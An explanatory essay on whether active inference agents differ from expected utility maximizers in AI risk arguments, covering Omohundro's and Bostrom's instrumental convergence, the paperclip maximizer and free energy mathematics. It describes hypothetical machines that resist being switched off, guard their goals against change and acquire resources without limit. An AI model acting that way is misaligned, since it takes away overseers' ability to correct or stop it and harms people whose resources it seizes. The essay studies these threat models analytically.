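# Active inference researchers' objections to the utility maximizer in arguments about AI risk

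## The two pictures of an agent

Active inference is a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience. It holds that an animal perceives and acts only to keep what it senses close to what it expects to sense. Some of the theory's proponents now design artificial agents on this principle, and several of them have used it to criticise a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI. That argument pictures a machine that maximizes something, usually the number of paperclips, and takes resources without limit because more resources mean more paperclips. The critics object that real agents act to stay in the states they expect to be in, rather than to maximize something, and that a machine built the same way would behave differently from the one in the argument.

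Each side uses its own mathematics, and a few familiar terms ("surprise", "belief", "risk", "free energy") have unusual meanings in active inference. So it helps to understand both pictures in some detail before asking who is right.

### The utility maximizer

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A utility maximizer has one fixed utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

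The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. We find Bangkok's by offering her a lottery ticket that gives her a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets the ticket or a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the ticket's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok's. She should take a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff over Bangkok and turn down one with a 70% chance. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam were set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and she would make the same choices.

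This only works if her preferences are orderly enough to fit on a scale. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how orderly they have to be, and arrived at four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
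- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. (The holiday example relied on this to find the 3/4.)
- Independence: if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

An agent whose preferences meet all four chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The converse holds too.

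Independence is the most consequential of the axioms. Suppose a coin toss decides the holiday. Tails means Amsterdam, and she chooses in advance where heads will send her. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she should choose Cardiff, since the Amsterdam branch is the same either way. This seemingly harmless rule means that she can care about each outcome and its probability, but not about the mix as a whole, such as how certain or varied it is. In experiments, many people pay extra for a sure thing in ways that break the axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk-aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences. Independence also matters here because the score an active inference agent gives a plan depends on the shape of a whole distribution.

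The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started with less money. Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

The theorem is about an agent's choices. It does not imply that the agent stores a utility function or calculates with one.

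### From the maximizer to the paperclips

Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this theorem to AI. He argued that advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", because a system's weaknesses can be exploited. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, describes an agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and so burns fuel driving in circles. In people and animals, competitors and natural selection remove such habits only if a rival is already exploiting them. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet and remove them if the repair takes few enough resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent with an explicit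 utility function.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on LessWrong (a forum where much AI alignment discussion takes place), treats this last step as a key assumption of Omohundro's, which seems right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is also less convinced by it, at least as it applies to an agent's probabilities. He points out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them.

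Bostrom's version rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. He compares this with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but the thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong, as long as a very intelligent agent could have some standing desire strong enough to override everything else. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine the goal one wants.

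Orthogonality alone gives no reason for fear, since a machine that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach might do nothing but count them. The fear comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro's list is similar, and his talk gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it cares only about chess, it has a reason to prevent that even without any fear of death. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for the same reason. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, which they do to avoid trouble that would interfere with everything else they want.

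Omohundro and Bostrom both put limits on this. Omohundro describes odd cases in which an agent would want to change its own utility function, for example to make a threat of retaliation credible. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has strong rivals or lacks easy ways to gather and use resources. His earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), also restricts the point about keeping one's goals to agents with a definite and clearly identified top goal. He says the reasoning need not apply to humans, who have a jumble of competing drives and often no such goal. He then recommends building superintelligence with an explicit top goal, so that a friendly machine would stay friendly.

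Of the five means, resource acquisition matters most in the dispute with active inference. Bostrom thinks that even a machine with modest wants would have reason to keep acquiring resources. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, settling one more star system takes almost no extra effort, so even a tiny benefit makes it worthwhile. A machine that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter for defences, or for computers that work out how to run the planet slightly better.

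In a footnote he goes further and imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then checks again. If the second check raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, its expected utility rises by only 0.0009 of the value of the whole task. But a maximizer will still check if checking has no downside and no other action scores higher, and it will keep acquiring resources so that it can keep checking. Giving a maximizer a limited goal therefore doesn't limit the resources it seeks, so long as it has nothing better to do.

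The paperclip maximizer is older than these two theses. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in its goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the example was originally meant to illustrate a different failure, in which people give a machine one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to a human. The difference matters little for this dispute, because both readings describe a capable agent that can always serve its goal a little better with more matter.

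None of this was written with active inference in mind. When Omohundro and Bostrom list "free energy" among the resources a machine would try to acquire, they mean usable energy in the physicist's sense, which is different from free energy in active inference.

### Active inference

Living things spend nearly all their time in a small share of the conditions that physics allows. A human body stays near 37 degrees Celsius, and a fish stays in water. An organism that wandered through all the conditions would soon die. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, described this in terms of probability.

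The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), the negative natural logarithm of its probability. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. This quantity doesn't depend on whether the agent feels startled. The probability comes from the agent's generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world, s, produce what the agent observes.

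Take an agent that looks out of a window and sees a wet street. Its model gives rain a 20% chance, and gives a wet street a 90% chance if it has rained and a 10% chance if it hasn't. The overall probability of a wet street is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the surprise is 1.35. With only two hidden states anyone can do this sum. A brain or a robot would have to add up every possible arrangement of its surroundings, which is hopeless. So the agent works with a guess about the hidden states, q(s), and with a quantity it can calculate, the variational free energy:

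F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never less than zero. E is an average, taken here over the guess. The KL part is known as complexity: how far the guess has moved from what the agent believed beforehand. The average that follows it is accuracy, or how well the guess explains the observation. A little algebra turns the same quantity into

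F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) || p(s|o)]

which is the surprise plus the distance between the guess and the correct answer, p(s|o). Since that distance can't be negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise. It is an upper bound.

If the agent ignores the wet street and keeps giving rain a 20% chance, its free energy is 1.86. If it raises the chance to 69%, the value given by Bayes' rule, its free energy drops to 1.35, which equals the surprise. Better perception cannot lower it further. To reduce future surprise, the agent must either improve its model, which is learning, or act so that it encounters observations its model makes probable.

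Statisticians call the probability of the observations under the model "model evidence", so an agent that keeps its surprise low gathers evidence for its own model. This is called "self-evidencing", a term the philosopher Jakob Hohwy brought into this literature with his 2016 article *The Self-Evidencing Brain*. It means acting and learning so that observations confirm the agent's own model, including its model of itself. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on AI, even states that model evidence "is the only thing that needs to be optimized".

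The white paper's account depends on an assumption it states in parentheses, that the agent's model encodes preferences as prior beliefs. The agent assigns a high prior probability to observing that it is warm and fed and a low one to observing that it is cold and hungry, then acts to make these expectations come true. This preferred distribution, written P(o), serves as the agent's goals. In an animal, evolution and experience would have shaped it. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that the user can specify it for a machine. The mathematics doesn't limit what the user can specify.

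To choose among plans, the agent scores each one by its expected free energy and favours the plan with the lowest score:

G(plan) = KL[Q(o|plan) || P(o)] + E[H(o|s)]

- Q(o|plan) is the agent's forecast: the probability of each observation if it follows the plan.
- P(o) is the preferred distribution.
- The KL part, called the divergence term in what follows, is therefore how far the forecast lies from what the agent prefers. Active inference researchers call it "risk", which is confusing in a discussion of dangerous machines.
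- H(o|s) is an entropy. It measures how unpredictable the observation would still be if the agent knew the hidden state, and E averages it over the hidden states the plan is likely to lead to. This is the ambiguity term.

Suppose an agent prefers its thermometer to read "warm" 90% of the time, and each of its two plans would give warm readings 80% of the time. Under one plan the thermometer works, so its reading shows whether the room is warm. Under the other it is broken and reads "warm" 80% of the time regardless of the room's temperature. The divergence term is 0.04 for both plans. The ambiguity term is zero with the working thermometer and 0.50 with the broken one, so the agent chooses the plan with the working thermometer, which has the lower total (0.04 against 0.54). Da Costa and colleagues compare this preference for clear observations to a man who has lost his keys at night and looks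 for them under the streetlight.

The divergence term falls to zero when the agent's forecast matches its preference, and rises again if the agent overshoots. Certainty of a warm reading would score 0.11 on this term, worse than the 80% forecast, because the agent prefers 90%. A count of paperclips has no such point beyond which more is worse, and the claim that a self-evidencing agent would not make paperclips forever is based on this difference.

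The score can also be rearranged:

G(plan) = −E[ln P(o)] − (expected information gain)

The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states from the observations, and it accounts for the curiosity that proponents emphasize. The other part is the log probability of each outcome under the preferred distribution, averaged over the forecast. This looks very much like an expected utility, and the two sides first have to settle whether the likeness makes the two pictures equivalent.

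The formula above compares an agent's forecasts and preferences about observations, so the agent might want a thermometer to read "warm". Da Costa and colleagues instead compare forecasts and preferences about external states, the condition of the world itself, so their agent would want the room to be warm.

### A principle and a design

The free energy principle, which people often conflate with active inference, is the claim that anything that persists, in the sense of keeping itself distinct from its surroundings, can be described as if it minimized surprise under a model of its world. This is broad enough that the white paper offers a mathematics of intelligence "from rocks to rockstars". In a 2018 interview Friston compared the principle to the principle of stationary action in physics and said that the free energy principle cannot be falsified. One can only ask whether a given system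 meets its assumptions.

Active inference, as a design, is much more specific. In Da Costa and colleagues' recipe, the designer supplies a prediction model and a preference model. The agent infers from what has happened so far which future courses of events it prefers, predicts what would follow from each available sequence of actions, and scores each sequence by its expected free energy. It then carries out the next action that comes out as most probable. An engineer can choose whether to build such an agent and can find out by experiment how it behaves. Da Costa and colleagues also present active inference as a description of biological agents, derived from physics on the assumption that such an agent responds deterministically to its environment. A single paper may therefore use the term in both senses, so readers have to check which sense applies in a given sentence.

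The difference matters a great deal for arguments about danger. If the free energy principle covers everything that persists, it covers a paperclip maximizer that persists, so it can't show that nobody will build one. A claim that a machine would be safer because it runs on active inference has to be about the machine's design, and it holds only for machines with that design. The utility maximizer can also be either a description or a design. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility, while Bostrom's machine, with its explicit top goal, is a proposal about what might be inside an agent.

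### Who takes part

The main active inference researchers in this debate are Friston; Lancelot Da Costa, a mathematician whose 2024 paper lists him at Imperial College London; Alex Kiefer, a philosopher; and Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist. Some of them have had a commercial interest in the design. The company VERSES sells active inference systems, and in the January 2024 version of Friston and colleagues' white paper, all twenty authors, including Kiefer, list its research lab as an affiliation. Those affiliations may have changed since then.

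The other camp consists of alignment theorists, who study how to make advanced AI pursue what people intend and what happens if it does not. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would resemble the brain, so he is the most familiar with the neuroscience. Richard Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and John Wentworth works on the mathematical theory of agents. Jan Kulveit and Roman Leventov are somewhere between the camps, because both take active inference seriously as an account of minds and both write out of worry about AI.

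## Whether free energy is a utility function under another name

Active inference researchers have long claimed that they can explain behaviour without appealing to rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tried to show this on a standard test problem, the mountain car. A car in a valley has to park high on one slope. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum it gains on the way down.

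In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, a programmer would reward the car for reaching the parking place. An algorithm would then calculate the value of each combination of position and speed, which is the total reward the car can expect from there on. The car would move towards combinations with higher values.

Friston and colleagues replaced the reward with a bell curve, centred on the parking place, that described where the car should usually be. They built a training world with extra forces and adjusted these until the positions of a car left to itself roughly matched the curve. A simulated agent, with its controls switched off, rode through this world for 16 short trials and learned how things move there. It came to expect that the landscape would carry it to the parking place. Then the experimenters removed the extra forces and switched the controls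 on. What the agent sensed no longer matched what it expected, and it could reduce the mismatch only by pushing the car. It backed up the opposite slope, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even in a simulated wind. When the experimenters lowered its confidence in what it had learned, the car rocked back and forth more than it needed to, and at still lower confidence it never left the valley floor.

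So an expected state can take the place of a reward. But there is still a goal, which the experimenters set by choosing the parking place and tuning a whole training world so that the agent would come to expect it. They concede that this world encodes "an implicit cost-function", and that value, in the control theorist's sense, looks like free energy with the sign reversed.

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, define the value of an observation as its log probability under the agent's model. They object that the usual notion is circular, since optimal behaviour is whatever maximizes value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. They argue that prior beliefs avoid this circularity because we can ask how learning and natural selection produced them. I don't think this makes the two accounts very different, because we can ask the same about what an animal finds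 rewarding.

The rest of the paper is more conciliatory than its definition, since its stated purpose is to accommodate optimal control within active inference. The method is to solve the control problem in the usual way, then give the agent a prior belief that its states will change as they would under the solution. An agent that acts to fulfil this belief takes the same actions. Friston and colleagues connect this with the complete class theorem from statistics, which states that any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule improves on in some cases without doing worse in others) is optimal for at least one pairing of prior beliefs with a cost function. The pairing need not be unique, so one can move content from the costs to the beliefs without changing the behaviour. In a second mountain-car simulation, they gave the agent a map of 1,024 combinations of position and speed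 and a prior belief that it would end up parked at the goal. It inferred the actions in between and reached the goal in 16 steps without any training.

Active inference researchers think that beliefs can express some behaviour that values can't, such as the loops in walking and handwriting. An agent that always moves to a state of higher value can't keep going round a loop, because its starting point would need to have a higher value when it returned than when it left. A belief about how one will move can describe the loop directly. This argument holds if value depends only on the agent's momentary state, but Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) mention a standard way around it in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. If the description of the present state includes the previous state and action, a reward can depend on movement and so can favour a loop.

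The claim about rewards is still current. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes active inference as a way of doing optimal control by probabilistic inference that "does not require an explicit reward function". That is correct, but it leaves open whether active inference has an implicit one.

### From rewards to probabilities and back

Give every outcome o a reward R(o), and define the preferred distribution as

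P(o) = exp(β × R(o)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(β × R) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that sets how sharp the preferences are. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1.386. Then exp(β × R) is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the agent prefers to observe A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A smaller β brings the two probabilities closer together, and a very large one puts nearly all the probability on A.

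Taking logarithms reverses the step:

ln P(o) = β × R(o) − ln Z

The log of the preferred probability, ln P(o), is therefore the reward R stretched by β and shifted by a constant. As the holiday example showed, stretching and shifting a utility function doesn't change the choices it leads to. So ln P(o) is a utility function, and a maximizer would make the same choices with it as with R.

A utility maximizer can also have preferences with a set point. If an animal's preferred distribution for its body temperature is a bell curve centred on 37 degrees, then its utility, ln P, falls with the square of the distance from 37. With a standard deviation of half a degree, utility is 2 units lower at 38 degrees than at 37, and 8 units lower at 39.

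One formal limit is that no preferred distribution exists if rewards increase without end over an infinite list of outcomes, because the normalizing constant Z is then infinite. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues assume a finite list of outcomes, which avoids the problem.

The divergence term can now be split in two:

KL[Q(o|plan) || P(o)] = −E[ln P(o)] − H[Q(o|plan)]

The first part is the plan's expected utility with the sign reversed. H is the entropy of the forecast, which is higher when the outcome is less predictable. Because the agent favors plans with low scores, it behaves like an expected utility maximizer that also gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes.

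The ambiguity term can cancel some or all of this bonus, and the remainder is the expected information gain. Both thermometers in the earlier example gave a forecast with an entropy of 0.50. For the broken one, the ambiguity term was also 0.50, which cancelled the whole bonus. The working one kept all of it, because its reading would resolve uncertainty about the room. If the agent can see the state of the world directly, the ambiguity is zero and the whole bonus remains.

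John Wentworth arrived at much the same mathematics from the alignment side in a LessWrong post about optimization in general, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021). He starts from the idea that to optimize something is to push it into a small set of states, and he makes this precise with codes. A good code gives short descriptions to outcomes that are probable under its model, and an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. He defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in one particular code, and shows that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The proof uses the logarithm step above in reverse. For any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, there is a model whose log probabilities are that function, rescaled and shifted.

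His result shows how the two pictures differ. The average length of a description equals the divergence between the forecast and the model plus the entropy of the forecast. A utility maximizer reduces the sum, while an active inference agent that sees the world directly reduces only the divergence. The agent therefore accepts outcomes that are hard to predict, provided their probabilities match the ones it prefers.

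### A choice that separates the two agents

An agent with the preferred distribution from before, 80% A and 20% B, can choose between two plans. One leads to A for certain, and the other leads to A with 80% probability and to B otherwise. The agent will see clearly which outcome it gets, so the ambiguity term is zero.

| Plan | Expected utility, with utility ln P | Entropy of the forecast | Divergence |
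|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 80% A, 20% B | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The utility maximizer takes A for certain. The active inference agent takes the mix, because the mix matches its preferences perfectly.

No other choice of utility function would remove the disagreement. The expected utility of a mix is a weighted average of the utilities of A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The active inference agent ranks the mix above both A for certain and B for certain because the mix has a divergence of 0, compared with 0.223 for A and 1.609 for B.

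This breaks the independence axiom. The agent prefers A to B, so independence requires it to keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third option, which can be A itself. If the third option makes up 80% of each mixture, A mixed with A is still A for certain, and B mixed with A is the 80/20 plan, with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. Independence requires the agent to prefer A for certain, but it prefers the 80/20 plan. Whether this violation would leave the agent worse off depends on how it behaves over a series of choices.

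If this is a mistake, it is an unusual one, because the agent gives up a sure thing for a gamble, while people who break the axiom in experiments tend to put extra value on a sure thing. This seems at odds with the statement by Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, that minimizing the divergence leads to risk-averse decisions. They mean that the agent avoids outcomes it strongly disfavours, which is true. An outcome with a preferred probability of one in a million has a log probability of −13.8, so even a small chance of it counts heavily against an action. But this caution comes from the logarithm, and a utility maximizer with the utility ln P would share it. The entropy bonus, which is the part of the score peculiar to active inference, favours uncertainty.

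How much the bonus matters depends on β. With the same rewards for A and B:

| β | Preferred chance of A | Divergence of A for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 80% | 0.223 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The 80/20 plan's divergence exceeds that of choosing A for certain by 0.2β − 0.500. Once β passes about 2.5, which corresponds to preferring A about 92% of the time, the agent chooses A for certain, as the maximizer does. It would still prefer a plan with a tiny chance of B, but at β = 10 that chance is about one in 22,000.

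A preferred distribution therefore contains information that a utility function doesn't. Multiplying β by ten may change an active inference agent's choices, although a maximizer would choose the same way if its utilities were scaled by that amount.

### Sharp preferences and long plans

Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues worked out when an active inference agent would act exactly as a reward maximizer should. They assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and knows the reward of every state, and they let β grow without limit, so that its preferences put all their probability on the states with the highest reward. The sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward. The entropy bonus matters only when several sequences have the same expected reward. The agent then picks the one that leaves its future states most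 open, and if it can't see the states directly, it also considers how informative its observations will be.

This result is about sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, and the best fixed sequence may be worse than a plan that adapts. Suppose an agent can open a box, which contains a red key or a blue key with equal probability, and then try either a red lock or a blue one. The lock that matches the key always yields a prize. The agent can instead take a ticket that wins the same prize 60% of the time, whatever it does next. It should open the box, look at the key and try the matching lock. But if it has to choose the lock before it sees the key, opening the box wins only half the time, so an agent that compares fixed sequences will take the ticket.

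The standard active inference scheme has this weakness because it scores every sequence of actions, adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with a given action, and picks the action with the largest total. That total includes sequences with later moves that a sensible agent would never make once it had seen the key. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the sharp limit the standard scheme is "Bellman optimal" when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. A Bellman optimal scheme gets as much expected reward as any rule could from every state.

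A newer version called sophisticated inference fixes this. It scores each action on the assumption that the agent will also choose its later actions well, given what it has learned by then. In the example, the agent works out what it would do with a red key and with a blue key, finds that both lead to the prize, and opens the box. In the sharp limit, sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps and coincides with backward induction, which plans from the last decision to the first. These results extend to agents that have to infer the state of the world from observations, as long as they infer it exactly. The published version generally approximates this inference, so it may fall short of optimal in practice.

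Whether an agent differs from a maximizer because of its preferences or because of poor planning matters for the argument about danger. An agent that takes the ticket has failed to think ahead, which doesn't make it more moderate than a maximizer. Its designers have good reason to correct that failure, and the correction brings the agent closer to a maximizer.

### Whether the theory requires the bonus

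When preferences are not sharp, the main difference between active inference and utility maximization is the entropy bonus, or the information gain that remains of it. If this bonus followed from the free energy principle, proponents could say that anything that persists must have it, but there are good reasons to doubt that it follows.

Reinforcement learning researchers have a framework very similar to active inference that starts from reward, called "control as inference". They add a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model for whether its behaviour at each moment was optimal. The probability of a yes is exp(reward), with rewards of zero or less so that it never exceeds 1. A reward of 0 makes a yes certain, and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of about 37%. The agent then assumes that it will have acted optimally, and infers which actions would make this likely. Since the logarithm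 of exp(reward) is the reward, this inference favours actions with a high expected reward. The usual version also includes a bonus for keeping the agent's actions random, so many agents from mainstream reinforcement learning aren't pure maximizers of expected reward either.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put the agent's goals. Active inference builds them into the agent's prior over observations, whereas control as inference leaves the model of the world unbiased and attaches the goals to an extra variable. As a result, active inference agents seek out information, while control as inference agents explore only at random. When Millidge and colleagues moved an active inference agent's goals from the prior to the likelihood (the part of the model that links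 states to observations), the agent stopped seeking information. Its objective became identical to that of control as inference for problems in which the agent sees the state directly. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts with optimal control in a partly hidden world and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) give a more direct reason for doubt in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. The usual argument for expected free energy is that an agent which minimizes free energy now must also expect to minimize it in future, so it should choose plans that will do so. This argument works only if expected free energy is the free energy of the future. Millidge and his coauthors constructed a quantity that bounds the surprise of future observations, as variational free energy bounds present surprise, and compared it with expected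 free energy.

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" extends free energy into the future in the most literal way. The result is an upper bound on −E[ln P(o)], the average surprise of future observations under the preferred distribution. That average is expected utility with its sign reversed, so this extension leads towards the maximizer. The bound also contains the expected information gain, with the opposite sign from the one it has in expected free energy, and so penalizes the agent for exploring. Subtracting the information gain from the bound gives expected free energy. The paper concludes that the curiosity in expected free energy is "present by construction" and doesn't come from minimizing free energy itself. Expected free energy also normally lies below the average surprise, and minimizing it pushes it further below.

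Millidge and colleagues would keep curiosity but derive it from another objective, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires, measured over both hidden states and observations. This objective contains the same information gain, and they find it easier to justify because an agent should try to make what will happen resemble what it wants to happen. That is a reasonable goal to build into a machine, but it is also an assumption about what the agent is for, and an engineer could make a different one.

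The 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues derives expected free energy from assumptions about physics, without using the free energy of the future. But in that derivation, the agent's "preferences" are the probabilities of possible courses of events given its history but not its future actions. They include whatever the agent itself tends to bring about. A machine that usually fills its surroundings with paperclips would, in this sense, prefer surroundings full of paperclips.

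### What a rewriting can settle

This explains how Da Costa and colleagues can claim that their framework is universal. Any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model of its preferences. Calling an agent an active inference agent in this broad sense therefore rules out very little, since a reward maximizer could be one.

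Utility functions have the same problem. The agent that chose the 80/20 mix over A can't be maximizing any utility function over A and B. But if an outcome can include the plan that led to it, we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent takes the mix and 0 to every other history, and the agent then maximizes expected utility. We could do this for any behaviour, even that of a rock, which would get a utility of 1 for staying where it is. We can't use such a function to predict behaviour, because we have to know what the agent does before we can write the function down.

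To predict an agent's behaviour, we have to specify the possible outcomes before we look at its choices, and then specify the shape of its preferences over them. If those preferences peak at 37 degrees, the agent will look for warmth when it is cold and shade when it is hot, whether we call the numbers utilities or log probabilities. If they keep rising with some quantity, and β is large, a utility maximizer and a free energy minimizer will both pursue more of it. Converting utilities to log probabilities preserves the shape of the preferences, so the conversion can't show that an agent with given preferences is safe under one description and dangerous under the other.

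The entropy bonus is a real difference that experiments could detect, though not very easily. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues point to evidence that people explore and keep their options open even when told to maximize reward. They acknowledge that this doesn't contradict reward maximization, because exploring usually leads to more reward later. A better test would be a choice like the one between A and the mix, where the agent has to give up some reward to get uncertainty that is of no use to it afterwards.

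## Why a self-evidencing agent is said not to make endless paperclips

Friston has commented on the paperclip story only in passing, in a podcast interview with Steven Parton, Singularity University's *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI* (1 May 2023). While explaining how an approach based on the free energy principle differs from mainstream machine learning, he discussed the objective function, the quantity a system works to raise or lower. He said the paperclip case is "disallowed under the free energy principle", because the whole point of the principle is sustainability.

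The transcript that Singularity published has "the paradox" at this point, not "paperclip". Software seems to have produced the text, which is full of misheard words. But Parton's next question mentions the paperclip model "being kind of forbidden", and a few minutes later Friston talks about AI and too many paperclips, so there is little doubt about what Friston meant.

He reasons that anything that lasts keeps returning to a set of characteristic states, and he calls whatever holds it there its constraints. A well-engineered system, or an ecosystem that will still be here in a century, must be constrained in this way. A machine that turned everything into paperclips would have no such constraints.

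Friston gave no derivation, and "disallowed" seems stronger than what he believes, since he qualified the claim almost at once. When Parton asked whether people might build systems that break the constraints, Friston said they could, for example by changing an environment too quickly. He could imagine such a future but thought it unlikely, partly because he thinks nobody would buy a harmful machine.

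The remark could mean that a paperclip maximizer can't exist, that it wouldn't last, or that a machine designed using active inference wouldn't become one. Engineers would care most about the last claim, which two papers make more precise.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, discusses homeostatic objectives, which reward an agent for keeping some variable near a target, as a thermostat does. He writes in a footnote that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximizer, since such an objective is more stable than a reward with no upper bound. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, note that the divergence term in expected free energy makes an agent avoid outcomes that its preferred distribution makes improbable. They conclude that expected free energy "promotes cautious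 behavior".

### Where the agent stops

A stabilizer could be moderate about how many paperclips it wants, or about how sure it wants to be of having them.

A preferred distribution that peaks at 32 paperclips rules out endless production, but so does a utility function with the same peak. Bostrom's machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips has such a utility function, and his worry was that it would never be sure enough that it had made them.

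To see what active inference adds on the question of sureness, suppose the preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.99 to having the right number of paperclips and 0.01 to having the wrong number. Suppose also that the agent will see clearly which it has, so the ambiguity term is zero. The table compares plans that secure the right number with different probabilities. It also shows the divergence for an agent with a much sharper preference (0.999999 for the right number).

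| Chance of the right number | Expected utility, with utility ln P (preference 0.99) | Divergence (preference 0.99) | Divergence (preference 0.999999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.240 | 0.041 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 0.999 | −0.015 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 1 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |

A maximizer of ln P scores higher with every step down the table, so no level of certainty is enough for it. The active inference agent with the 0.99 preference improves until it reaches 0.99 and then stops, because more certainty would worsen its score. This is the strongest form of the stabilizer argument, since the agent forgoes extra safeguards even when they require no resources.

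This moderation is odd because the agent prefers a 0.99 probability of success to a higher one. If success were otherwise certain, the agent would deliberately add a 1% chance of failure, because doing so would lower the score it minimizes. Few customers would accept that in a paperclip machine, let alone in a machine that runs a power station. The obvious repair is to raise the preferred probability of success.

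With this repair, as the last column shows, the agent with the sharper preference cuts its divergence from 0.082 to 0.006 by raising its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, and it has reason to continue until its chance of failure is one in a million. It then stops too, but Bostrom's argument about safeguards applies well before that point.

In the discussion under his *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov writes that the goals of real agents are almost never sharp, and arguably never. He may be right about animals, but a machine's designer sets the sharpness as a number, and a designer who wants the machine to be reliable has a reason to set it high.

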